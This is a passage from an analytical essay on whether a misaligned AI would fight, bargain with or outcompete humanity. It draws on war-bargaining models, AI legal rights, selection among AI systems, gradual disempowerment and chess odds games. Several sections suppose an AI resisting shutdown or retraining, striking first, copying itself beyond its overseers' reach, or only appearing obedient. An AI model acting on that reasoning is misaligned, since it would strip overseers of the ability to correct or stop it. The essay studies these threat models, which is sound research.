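He describes one situation in which even the paperclip maximiser would change its goal. A more powerful AI captures it and demands that it start caring about ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor can find. If it agrees, the captor will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, about the size of a mountain. The maximiser agrees because this leads to more paperclips. An AI that no moral argument could sway might therefore still respond to a good enough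 offer.

### Mutual benefit, avoidance and indifference

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, Brennan-Marquez argues that powerful agents with different goals usually settle into one of three relationships:

- In mutualism, each side gets something from the other. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves deter other predators. The wolves leave the young alone, and the monkeys help them find rodents.
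- In avoidance, fighting costs more than keeping apart. Humans could try to exterminate jellyfish, but it is easier to swim somewhere else.
- In indifference, one side barely notices the other, as with humans and most plankton.

Brennan-Marquez sees no reason to expect AI to break this pattern. Greater ability would make it easier for an AI to wipe people out, but also easier to avoid them or work with them.

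This argument has two problems. First, most pairs of species hardly compete, so a count of peaceful pairs is weak evidence of what happens when a stronger species wants what a weaker one has. Brennan-Marquez acknowledges that humans have done great harm to many rainforest species while being indifferent to them. An AI that wanted ever more land and electricity could do the same to humans. Second, some of his peaceful outcomes would be defeats for humans. He suggests that an AI might domesticate people and that they might flourish, as pet cats do, but they would still have lost the contest for control.

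People also differ from jellyfish in that they could build another AI. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues in a footnote that killing people would be much easier than watching them closely enough to stop them from creating a rival superintelligence. A commenter on the essay thinks this reason matters mainly for a weak AI, because a very powerful one could protect itself from humanity with less than a trillionth of its resources. Whether a very powerful AI cared even slightly about people could then determine whether they survive. If the commenter is right, an AI is most likely to act out of fear when it could win a war, but not easily.

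### What each side would accept instead of fighting

People with conflicting goals can negotiate. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave political scientists a standard way to think about negotiations that could end in war. He began with the puzzle of why wars happen at all. War harms both sides, so whatever division they end up with, both would have been better off agreeing to it beforehand.

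In his example, two people can split $100 if they agree on how. Otherwise, each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning all $100. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

An AI and humanity can take the place of the two people, with control over the future as the prize. Say the prize is worth 1, the AI would win with probability 0.9, and fighting would cost each side 0.05. Then fighting is worth

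0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 to the AI, and

0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 to people.

Both sides would rather accept any settlement that gives the AI a share between 0.85 and 0.95 than fight. In general, if the AI wins with probability p, and fighting reduces the AI's payoff by c_A and people's by c_P, the range runs from p − c_A to p + c_P. The range is wider if either side dislikes risk.

So the two sides can avoid a war even when the AI has a 90% chance of winning, but the settlement leaves people with only 5 to 15% of a prize that they now hold almost entirely. Even without fighting, the AI benefits from being likely to win, because the terms of the settlement depend on its chance of winning. Someone who predicts a settlement may therefore agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about who would win a war, and disagree only about whether it would happen.

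A small share need not mean poverty. If the economy grew a hundredfold, 5% of it would be five times what humanity has now. But people would no longer make most of the important decisions, and the calculation doesn't show how they would divide their share among themselves.

People's share also shrinks as the AI gets stronger:

| AI's chance of winning | Cost to the AI | Cost to people | People's share in a settlement |
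|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 45–55% |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5–15% |
| 99% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0–6% |
| 99% | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0–1.1% |

People can get at most 1 − p + c_A, which is the AI's chance of losing plus the value it would lose by fighting. For a vastly superior AI, both are close to zero. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model only to AI with roughly human-level power. He observes that the model does not apply to humans who step on ant-hills.

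### Why bargains break down

Fearon considers three explanations for why two sides might fight even if some deal is always better than war. Each side may hide information, they may be unable to make promises that will hold, or what they are fighting over may be impossible to divide.

Hidden information can make both sides too confident. Suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at 90% but people put it at 50%. With the same costs of fighting as before, the AI won't accept less than 85% of the prize and people won't offer more than 55%. They could compare what they know, but each side gains by exaggerating its strength, so neither has much reason to believe the other.

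Goldstein expects this problem to be unusually bad between AI and people. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of winning a war against people from its score on a multiple-choice test, and no such war has ever happened to learn from. Many people may also assume that AI systems will always be docile, and so never think of bargaining with one. An AI could demonstrate its strength, but that might prompt its overseers to shut it down while they still could.

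The second explanation concerns promises. Imagine that control is worth 1 a year for two years, and that whoever wins a war keeps control for both. The AI would have a 20% chance of winning this year and a 90% chance next year, and a war would cost each side 0.05. If people fight now, they can expect

2 × 0.8 − 0.05 = 1.55.

If humans keep the peace, the AI can offer them everything this year, which is worth 1. But next year it will be strong enough to demand 95%, leaving them 0.05. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.05 to them, and they do better to attack at once.

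Both sides would prefer a deal in which the AI took only 20% each year. People would get 1.6 in total and the AI would get 0.4, compared with the 0.35 it could expect from a war this year. But nothing would make the AI keep to this deal next year. Fearon stresses that neither side has to be mistaken or unusually greedy for war to break out. The declining side may not even expect an attack, but it fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept later.

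A small change in power can be enough. In Fearon's full model, the bargaining goes on for ever, and a prize in the next round is worth a fraction δ of the same prize now. If the AI's chance rises from p₁ to p₂ after the first round, people will attack at once when

δp₂ − p₁ > c_P(1 − δ)².

If δ is 0.9 and people would lose a whole round's prize by fighting a war, a rise from 20% to 24% is enough, because 0.9 × 0.24 − 0.2 = 0.016, which is more than 0.01. This rise is enough partly because the model lets the side that is growing stronger make all the demands.

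An AI could grow in power much faster than that. METR finds that the length of tasks that leading models can complete doubles about every four months, although task length doesn't directly measure their chance of winning a war. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large shifts: models improve with more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems can help build better AI systems. He considers sudden jumps the most dangerous because they leave little time to adjust a deal. People would have a reason to shut an AI down early, and an AI that foresaw this would have a reason to strike first.

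Goldstein therefore wants limits on how fast AI capabilities can increase. In Fearon's model, too, a rising power can gain by limiting its own strength, because this removes the reason to attack it. But people and AIs would probably disagree about those limits. People would want an off switch, and an AI with long-term goals would want to improve itself. A compromise on either issue would change who was likely to win the next dispute.

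Promises also fail when striking first gives a big advantage. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose the AI would win 90% of the time if it struck first but only 70% if people did, and that each side would lose the equivalent of 5% of the prize by fighting. The AI then needs at least 85% of the prize to hold back, while people will hold back only if the AI gets no more than 75%, so no division satisfies both. Repeating the game doesn't help, because the loser may not survive to the next round.

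Fearon doubts that this advantage often causes wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the value of striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. An AI might have more to gain from surprise, for example if it could copy itself beyond its overseers' reach before they noticed.

He is least convinced by the third explanation, that some prizes cannot be divided. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. In principle the candidates could have taken turns, or one side could have paid the other. Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) goes further, arguing that indivisible prizes are really a problem of commitment. That seems true of an off switch. The two sides could agree on who may use it and when, but each would need assurance that the other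 would keep the agreement.

### Legal rights as a way to keep the peace

Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib think the law makes the problem worse. An AI system is its owner's property. If it shares only 40% of the owner's goals, the owner has good reason to replace it with one that shares 80%, and the police and courts will back the owner. An AI that understands this has good reason to resist. Threats of punishment will not deter it, because it already expects to lose everything.

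In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model the conflict between an AI and people as a game in which each side can either attack the other or ignore it. For people, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. The first number in each pair is the AI's payoff and the second is people's.

| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
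| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Whatever people do, the AI does better by attacking. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if they attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they don't. The same is true for people. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, as corporations can. People might then give an AI computing time in return for a cancer cure, and both would be better off. Courts can enforce ordinary deals like this, and a long series of them would give each side a reason to keep the other around. A promise not to destroy humanity would be unenforceable, because nobody would be left to sue. A right not to be shut down would not work as well, because it benefits the AI only by making people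 worse off, and people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI improved.

In the table, peace would be better than a surprise attack only if trade added more than 2,000 to each side's payoff from peace. Salib and Goldstein expect the long-run gains from trade to be enormous, so it may add that much. But a side that expects an attack would still get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. Trade can make peace the best choice for a side that expects peace from the other, but it doesn't create that expectation.

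The rights would also change who was likely to win. An AI that can earn and keep money starts from a better position, so each trade might shift power in the way Goldstein warns about in his paper on war. Salib and Goldstein consider this danger smaller than it looks, because the AI would also have more to lose, for instance if courts could fine it. Their answer is reasonable as long as the courts are stronger than the AI and the AI expects to gain more from future trade than from a takeover.

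It is also unclear why an AI company would agree to this, since it would have to start paying for output it would otherwise own. Paying might be worthwhile if the AI were misaligned and too dangerous to switch off, but by then the company might have little bargaining power.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their results depend on the payoffs they chose, and that people's greater initial resources could change those results. They also treat all AI systems as one player, which in effect assumes the unity that Karnofsky needed for his argument from numbers. Their proposal is meant for AI of "moderate power", which is strong enough to have some chance of escaping control but would run a real risk by fighting. A much stronger AI might not need anything that people could sell.

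### What people would have left to sell

People might have something to sell even if AI were better than them at everything. This is because trade depends on comparative advantage, which belongs to whoever gives up least by doing a task. Suppose that an AI with robots and a human mechanic can each spend an hour designing machine parts or repairing machines:

| | Designs per hour | Repairs per hour | What one repair costs |
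|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 10 | 10 designs |
| Person | 1 | 2 | half a design |

The AI designs a hundred times as fast as the person and repairs five times as fast. But in the time it takes to make one repair, the AI could make 10 designs, while the person could make only half a design in the time they take. If the AI gives the person 5 designs for each repair, both gain. In an hour, the person makes two repairs and receives 10 designs instead of making one design. The AI saves the 12 minutes those repairs would have taken it, makes 20 designs in that time, and gives the person 10 of them.

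Salib and Goldstein use this principle to argue that human work could remain valuable for much longer than many people expect. If AI time is extremely valuable, it makes sense to leave less valuable tasks to humans.

However, comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage. The AI can do the mechanic's two repairs in 12 minutes, so nobody will pay her more for them than 12 minutes of AI time costs. If an hour of AI time costs $1,000, she can earn up to $200 an hour. If it costs $1, she can earn at most 20 cents. She still gains from trade, because an hour of designing would earn her only one cent, but she can't live on 20 cents an hour unless food and housing become extremely cheap as well. Her wage therefore depends on how scarce AI remains, and chipmakers are working to make it more abundant.

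People who own land, power stations or computers could live on the income from them instead. But the argument from trade assumes that both sides keep what they own. An hour of the mechanic's work lets the AI make 20 more designs. It gains at most 19 of them, because she would be better off designing for herself if it gave her less than one. If the land and electricity that support her for an hour could run the AI for 12 minutes, the AI could take them, make 20 designs and keep them all. *But why would the AI kill us?* also suggests in its footnotes that human workers could be replaced with a drone that doesn't have to be paid.

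An AI would also lose something by taking people's property, and in Fearon's model that loss helps people in the same way as gains from trade. If trade were worth an extra 10% of the prize to each side in the earlier example, the smallest share the AI would accept would fall from 85% to 75%. People could then keep up to a quarter of the prize, but they might also settle for less than before, because fighting would end the trade for them too. An AI that needed nothing from people and could take what they had with little loss would have no such reason to leave them a share.

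## The case that markets and selection favour AI without any outwitting

Competition can push a company to let an AI make its decisions without anyone being tricked. If rival companies do it and become faster and cheaper, the company can either follow them or lose customers. Enough choices like this could move control of the economy from people to machines without a fight or a bargain. This would require AI to be better at the work and people to keep rewarding whoever hands over the most control.

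### Natural selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, argued in 2023 that natural selection favours AIs over people. Selection does not require genes, or even living things. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for it:

- (Variation) Individuals differ from one another.
- (Inheritance) Later individuals resemble the earlier ones they derive from.
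- (Differing success) Some kinds spread faster than others.

Hendrycks expects AI to meet all three. Armies, firms and households will want different systems, developers will build new models from the designs and data of old ones, and customers will take up some models and abandon others. Web browsers went through something similar. Chrome added features that people wanted while Internet Explorer fell behind, and Microsoft eventually switched to a browser based on Chrome's underlying technology.

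Browser users benefited from this, so selection among AI systems need not be bad for people. The danger depends on which traits spread. Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if it tends to spread its own kind at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. He imagines one company that tells its AI never to break the law, and another that tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, plus some profitable things the first can't, so it will tend to earn more and other companies will copy it. He also imagines two AIs, one easy to switch off and the other so involved in its owner's daily work that switching it off would be a nuisance. After a few rounds of cost-cutting, most of the AIs still running will be hard to switch off, even though nobody wanted that.

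Hendrycks doubts that the mechanisms that lead animals to help one another would protect people, because each could lead AIs to cooperate among themselves and leave people out. Animals help their relatives, but AIs would be much more closely related to each other than to us. Animals also return favours, but this would give an AI a reason to help people only while they had something to offer. Groups that cooperate can beat groups that cheat, but once people contribute nothing, a group of only AIs will beat a mixed one.

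The example of the two companies is weaker than it looks, because an AI that breaks the law has more options but also exposes its owner to fines and prison. It does better only where law enforcement is weak or slow. Human traders are also tempted to break the law, and some honest ones have stayed in business.

### Breeders and wild populations

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions but consider them very easy to meet. Evolution in the wild mostly works through small, blind changes that parents pass to their offspring. AI developers make large, deliberate changes with some idea of what will happen, borrow freely from competitors, and decide which systems to keep. Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI to domesticated animals. Competition can be ruthless when breeders let only a few animals reproduce, but the winners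 may be the most docile.

They agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which superintelligent AIs "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision. Selection could then make those AIs as dangerous as he fears. Boudry takes this route to selfish AI more seriously than the usual argument that power is useful for almost any goal. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he finds it strange that writers on AI risk have neglected selection in favour of that argument, since selection is known to produce selfish and aggressive creatures.

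In *Evolvable AI*, the biologists and AI researchers Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They want to keep AI in breeder scenarios. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they recommend central human control over the reproduction of AI systems, and want that control to be absolute. This would be hard to achieve, because anyone can download some quite capable models and modify them at home.

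Breeding is a good answer to the claim that selection must produce selfish AI, but it doesn't show what selection will produce. Some breeders wanted fighting dogs, and an army or a company close to bankruptcy might likewise prefer an AI with few scruples. The rest of humanity would have no say in that choice. Breeders can also select only for traits they can see. Hendrycks points out that an AI that only appears useful may spread as well as one that is useful, and the same is presumably true of an AI that only appears obedient.

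### How fast a better competitor takes over

Even if AI-run firms do better than firms run by people, it matters how much better. Suppose they begin with 1% of a market and grow by a fraction a each year, while the other firms grow by a fraction h. The ratio between the two groups starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by (1 + a)/(1 + h) every year. They draw level after

t = ln 99 / ln[(1 + a)/(1 + h)] years.

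If AI-run firms grow 12% a year against 10%, this is

4.595 / 0.0180 ≈ 255 years.

If they grow 50% a year against 10%, it is

4.595 / 0.310 ≈ 15 years.

| Years from the start | AI-run share, 12% against 10% | AI-run share, 50% against 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 18% |
| 15 | 1.3% | 51% |
| 20 | 1.4% | 83% |

AI-run firms "outcompete" human ones in both cases. But 255 years is roughly the time since the early Industrial Revolution, and nobody should expect the same firms, laws or growth rates to last that long. With the larger advantage, AI-run firms would have less than a twentieth of the market after five years. A government looking at the market then might reasonably decide to wait, but ten years later those firms would have more than half.

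A handicap also matters much more when the advantage is small. If taxes, insurance or suspicious customers took three percentage points off the growth of AI-run firms, the ones growing at 12% would drop to 9%, lose market share and never reach half the market. The ones growing at 50% would drop to 47% and reach half the market in about 16 years instead of 15.

No one knows which case is closer to the truth, and the advantage probably varies a lot between industries. The calculation also assumes that no firm switches groups. A human-run firm that is losing customers can hand its decisions to an AI, which would speed up the change, or it can buy AI tools and keep its managers, which might stop the change.

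### What distrust costs an AI worker

Grace thinks AI systems have a serious handicap as workers, because employers don't understand them well enough to know what they value or how they will behave. A slightly misaligned system is worth less because it does the job slightly wrong, and so is a perfectly aligned one if buyers can't tell that it is aligned.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an AI agent would save a company $20,000 a year compared with an employee who uses AI tools, and that a serious failure, such as a leak of all its customers' data, would cost $3 million. If the company can't rule out a 1% chance of this each year, its expected loss is

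0.01 × $3,000,000 = $30,000,

and it should keep the employee. It should do so even if the agent is in fact completely reliable, because it has no way to find out.

This protection can fail when the company doesn't bear all the damage. If customers and other outsiders would suffer nine-tenths of it, the company's own expected loss is only $3,000, and it will use the agent. Grace similarly says that companies will probably use AI that pursues goals more independently than is best for society, because some of the harm falls on other people. Liability laws that make companies pay for the whole loss would bring the company's calculation back in line with society's.

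People's distrust of an AI also fades over time. In one of Hendrycks's stories, people check an AI's work carefully at first but stop after months or years without a mistake, because checking is expensive. They may be right to stop if the AI's record is good evidence of how it will handle the next task, but the record is weaker evidence if that task is bigger or gives the AI more to gain.

Grace has another reason to think the advantage might be modest. A company rarely has to choose between an AI agent and an unaided person, since its staff can use AI too. She compares the agent to someone who can multiply in her head, and the employee to someone who needs a calculator. Mental arithmetic is useful when shopping, but it hardly helps when buying a house, because a minute with a calculator adds little to the work involved. She suspects that agents will have their biggest lead in quick, minor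 tasks and in fast-moving situations, and only a small one in large, important tasks. If she is right, the growth rates for work that carries real power may be closer to 12% against 10%. Governments could then offset the difference by subsidising human involvement or putting AI systems at some disadvantage.

Her argument is strongest when a decision can wait. Even a very good adviser can't help a manager who needs an hour to think when rivals decide in seconds.

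### Advantages that people can't copy

People need not fall behind a misaligned AI if they can use the same methods. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) describes this idea as a possible assumption in arguments about AI. Under that assumption, whatever strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an analogous one to gain about as much "flexible influence". This means things like money, which people can gather now and decide how to use later.

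The name comes from a proof that the second player can't have a guaranteed win in certain symmetrical games where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any move and then steal that strategy. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible.

In the market calculation, the assumption makes a equal to h. If people begin with 99% of the resources and have AI about as good as the misaligned kind, their resources would grow as fast as the misaligned AI's, and they would keep their 99%. They would keep it even if AI were far cleverer than people, provided that some of it worked for them. The shares would change only if the misaligned AI had an advantage that people could not copy.

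Christiano's post is largely a list of ways in which the assumption could fail. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a comment on it, sorts many of them by what makes some goals easier to pursue than others:

- It is easier to build an AI to pursue a goal that is easy to check, such as profit, than one that is hard to check, such as a good life. The same is true of building an institution.
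- Simple goals are easier to coordinate around.
- Some values need living people to decide, eventually, what to spend the resources on. An AI with a fixed goal doesn't have to keep anyone alive.
- While people still matter, it helps to have values that are easy to argue for.

The comment adds that the original argument requires a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In the real world, one side can also threaten to destroy things the other values.

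The advantage of having goals that are easy to check is probably the most troubling, because it requires no hostility and already exists among people. A fund that cares only about its returns can judge every decision by them, while a charity that wants children to flourish has to argue about what flourishing means.

Wei Dai, replying to Christiano's post, thinks people's own mistakes would also hold them back. An AI that defers to its users will respect their errors, and they may forbid a subtle strategy because they can't follow it, while a misaligned AI has no such users to limit it. Christiano answered that he was imagining users who ask for something much broader, roughly to make them money and keep them in control of it, and that a good enough AI could work out the rest. This would remove much of the handicap, but people would have to trust many decisions they don't understand, and so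 would lose some of the control they were trying to keep.

Christiano also had a worry that doesn't depend on a difference in skill. Some people might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Others may care little about the distant future and so spend what they have while the AI saves.

### Richer, but with less say

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control even if every AI did what its owner asked. Economies and governments serve people fairly well at present. This is partly because people vote and shop, but Kulveit and colleagues think the bigger reason is that neither economies nor governments can work without people. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of the United States' economic output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. Most people have money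 because companies need their work, and that money gives companies a reason to make what people want.

If AI does the work, the income from it no longer goes mainly to workers. Companies then have less reason to make what workers want, and each has a strong reason to replace its remaining staff before its competitors replace theirs. People may also stop training for jobs that they expect AI to take, which would make AI even more necessary.

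Governments similarly depend on people to pay taxes and staff offices and the army. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI to one funded by oil, which has less need to listen to its citizens. A government funded by AI could also automate its police, whereas even dictators have had to worry that human officers might refuse an order or join a coup.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that having the state tax AI companies and share out the money wouldn't solve the problem, because people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies would use their growing wealth to lobby against limits on AI, and countries that adopted strict limits could fall behind those that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, though perhaps important ones.

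"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes, neither of which requires anyone to break a contract. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but make a shrinking share of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid humans for land and energy until people struggle to buy necessities, like a worker whose comparative advantage earns her less than she needs to live on.

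A sceptic can repeat Grace's point that the gains will go to the AI's human owners. This is a strong reply to anyone who treats the market share of AI-run firms as the AIs' own wealth, since an AI could run every shop in a country and own nothing. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that owning the old source of wealth is not enough to keep power when a new one grows faster. But the entrepreneurs could own factories, which the law doesn't currently let an AI do.

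Ownership protects people only if they can use it. A shareholder who can dismiss the AI and hire another manager is still in charge. If every alternative would bankrupt the company, she must keep the AI or lose her money, and her legal right to dismiss it doesn't help her much. Most people also own very little, so the owners might keep control while nearly everyone else lost it.

### Pressure and pushback

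Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that writers on gradual disempowerment describe only feedback that makes things worse. He expects people to notice what is happening to them, organise and push back, possibly well before AI is capable of running a society. Expectations alone can cause a crisis, as when customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. His objection is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss regulation, taxes and social norms against overly autonomous AI. But they spend more effort explaining why resistance would be difficult than considering what it might achieve. Jedlička shows only that outcomes other than a smooth decline are possible, not that resistance would succeed.

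One small episode shows both an unwanted trait spreading and companies acting against it. Kulveit and colleagues describe how, in early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, defensive and sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Conversations with it went viral, and the posts and news stories about them became part of the text on which developers trained later models. Models from other companies, such as Llama 3.1 405B, would then behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. Sydney spread without anyone intending it, because people enjoyed sharing the conversations and models reproduced the personality easily.

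AI companies now usually modify the models they offer to customers to prevent behaviour like Sydney's. This is selection by breeders, and it seems to work. But this was an easy case, since the behaviour was conspicuous and presumably bad for business. A trait that raised profits and was hard to notice would be a much better test of whether companies can breed AI for everyone's benefit.

Customers may not always want restraint, either. Kulveit and colleagues note that a growing number of people describe leading AI models as close friends, and that some are trying to reduce the stigma of romantic relationships with AI. Hendrycks expects people who rely on an AI for company to resist switching it off, even if it becomes dangerous in other ways. Jedlička lists both attachment and reactance, the tendency to resist when one feels pushed, among the forces that will shape the spread of AI. Both reactions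 could be common in the same society, and it is hard to predict which group of voters would win an election.

Jedlička borrows a metaphor from Roland's book *War and Technology*: a new technology opens a door, but people decide whether to walk through it. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that people can't decide freely once a competitor has adopted the technology. They are right about a company acting alone, but much less clearly right about a government that can make the same rule for every company in its market. Even a government has foreign rivals, though, which is why they emphasize international coordination so strongly.

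How long anyone can hold out against handing decisions to AI depends on how large an advantage AI gives. A company whose AI-run rivals grow two percentage points faster can keep its human managers for decades and hardly notice the loss. If the rivals grow 40 points faster, it has a few years at most, unless the law restricts them too. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, which would give governments some warning of which case they were in.

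## How far skill makes up for a worse start: chess at odds

The Conversion premise is that an AI's skill would outweigh humanity's better starting position. Nobody can test this with armies or economies, but chess players test a small version of it in odds games, where the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. The players' ratings in normal chess measure the gap in skill, the missing pieces are the gap in resources, and the results show which matters more.

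### An amateur against Stockfish

In 2023 the pseudonymous blogger titotal described his games against the engine Stockfish 14 in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*. He put his rating at about 1100 and the engine's at 3549. If both sides start with all their pieces, the Elo formula predicts that he would score about one point in 1.3 million games.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | His win rate | Full-strength opponent who would give the same result |
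|---|---|---|
| Queen | about 90% | rated about 720 |
| Two bishops | about 50% | rated about 1,100 |
| Rook | about 2% | rated about 1,780 |

By this measure, starting without a rook lowered Stockfish's rating by nearly 1,800 points, and starting without the queen lowered it by more than 2,800. The figures are rough, because he played only ten games at queen odds and won once in about fifty games at rook odds.

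He tried to avoid blunders and trade pieces whenever he could. On the usual scale, where a queen counts as 9 points and a knight or bishop as 3, he began at queen odds with 39 points against 30, or 30% more. Once both sides had traded off all their knights and bishops, he had 27 against 18, or 50% more, and the engine had fewer pieces left to set traps with. This method worked badly at rook odds because a rook starts in the corner and usually joins the game late. Until then he was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms, and most of his lead was gone by the time his extra rook could do anything. Overseers could have the same trouble with a legal power that takes months to use.

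An advantage is also worth less to someone who doesn't know how to use it. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who thinks an extra knight is worth around 1,000 rating points to an International Master (the rank below grandmaster) but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon blunder a piece back. Humans would start a contest with an AI with many advantages, but they have never been in one before and may not use those advantages well.

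titotal concludes that there is always some imbalance in resources that no amount of intelligence can overcome. People who say that one simply can't expect to beat a superior opponent would, by the same reasoning, have expected Stockfish to beat him without its queen.

### An engine built for a different game

Stockfish's developers test it in games where both sides start with the same pieces, and it chooses its moves as if the opponent will find the best reply. A side without its queen loses to the best replies whatever it plays, so the engine has little reason to prefer a confusing position to a simple one. A strong human giving odds would look for confusing positions. titotal suspected that a grandmaster might do better than the engine here, by setting traps that an amateur would fall into.

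Some of his readers predicted that somebody could build a far better odds player, and they were soon right. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source project whose engine, Leela, learned chess by playing against itself. By early 2024 its developers were offering odds games on the free website Lichess. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put the queen-odds version at about 1800 on the site's scale for rapid games, which last roughly 10 to 30 minutes. titotal's rating on that scale was 1600. A gap of 200 points gives him an expected score of

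1 / (1 + 10^(200/400)) ≈ 0.24,

compared with the 90% he scored against Stockfish at the same odds. By that December, Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) estimated the queen-odds version at 2000 to 2700, depending on the speed of the game. One reviewer on the forum copy of titotal's essay, *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, wrote that Leela had left its main result "severely undermined".

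That seems a fair judgment of the numbers. But the more general claim, that some handicaps are too big for any skill to overcome, doesn't depend on how well Stockfish plays without its queen.

### Preparing for the opponent who is actually there

Leela Chess Zero's developers first used a setting called contempt, which makes the engine expect weaker replies. This worked for some handicaps but not others. They report that when a bishop was missing, the network that evaluates positions seemed to "hallucinate" it back onto the board.

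The next step was to train networks specially for odds games. Kaufman, who tunes the odds programs and runs them on his home computers, explains in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that each network learned from 100,000 to 500,000 games in which Leela played a piece down against networks that imitated human players. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that an early version played an 18-game match at knight odds against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes each plus 10 seconds a move, and won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2. An older engine, Komodo Dragon, had won 3, drawn 8 and lost 10 in its three knight-odds matches against grandmasters.

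Two other matches give a cleaner comparison, because the grandmasters had almost identical ratings and played part of each match at the same speed, three minutes plus two seconds a move. In March 2024 David Navara scored 4.5 out of 6 in these games against Leela with contempt alone. In December Awonder Liang scored 2 out of 10 against the specialised network, as Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) records. By the Elo formula, Leela's performance improved by about 430 points in nine months, though 16 games are too few for a precise estimate.

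titotal's readers had given two reasons why Stockfish would play badly at odds: its developers had not prepared it for positions with a queen missing, and it made no attempt to exploit weak play. The new networks addressed both at once, so their success doesn't show which mattered more. An experiment on the search gets closer to an answer. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, changed only the way Leela looks ahead.

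An engine of this type examines possible future positions one after another. At the opponent's turns, an ordinary search spends more and more of its effort on the replies that turn out to be good, so the longer it runs, the stronger the opponent it prepares for. Joshi's version fixes the proportions of the opponent's replies after a set number of looks at a position. Suppose that after ten looks it has tried a natural capture seven times and the only sound defence three times. It will keep treating the capture as 70% likely, even after finding that the capture loses, so it can steer towards that position as a human setting a trap would.

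Joshi tested both kinds of search at queen odds against the same opponent:

| Positions examined per move | Wins, ordinary search | Wins, Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Giving the engine 25 times as much computing made it worse when it used ordinary search, but much better when its search allowed for an imperfect opponent. Against people online, this change to the search added about 150 rating points.

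Not all of the improvement comes from exploiting human weakness. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025), a forum member suggested that Leela's tricks would fail against other engines. Kaufman disagreed, arguing that the side with less material should avoid even trades against any opponent, because being behind 8 to 9 in material is better than being behind 4 to 5. titotal uses the same arithmetic from the point of view of the player who is ahead.

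The estimate of what skill could overcome in chess rose between 2023 and 2026, although the rules stayed the same and people's skill changed little. It rose because titotal had tested a program that wasn't built to play at odds, and developers later built programs that were. A failed attempt from a bad position sets a lower limit on what skill can achieve, but it is little evidence of the upper limit. The same is true of any test in which today's AI fails to overcome a disadvantage. Language models also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so their ability to anticipate people's mistakes may start out closer to Leela's than to Stockfish's.

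### Masters and grandmasters a piece ahead

On 29 November 2025, 19 players played Leela at a chess club in Jerusalem at classical speed, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. There was prize money, and the organisers could rule out cheating. Leela began 31 games without a rook and won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, against players with an average rating of 2166. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* gives this as a performance rating of 2321, slightly above the 2300 required for the FIDE Master title. Leela was moving at blitz speed and playing up to 12 games at once on a home computer. Of the 17 people who played at rook odds, 12 were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often better than their ratings.

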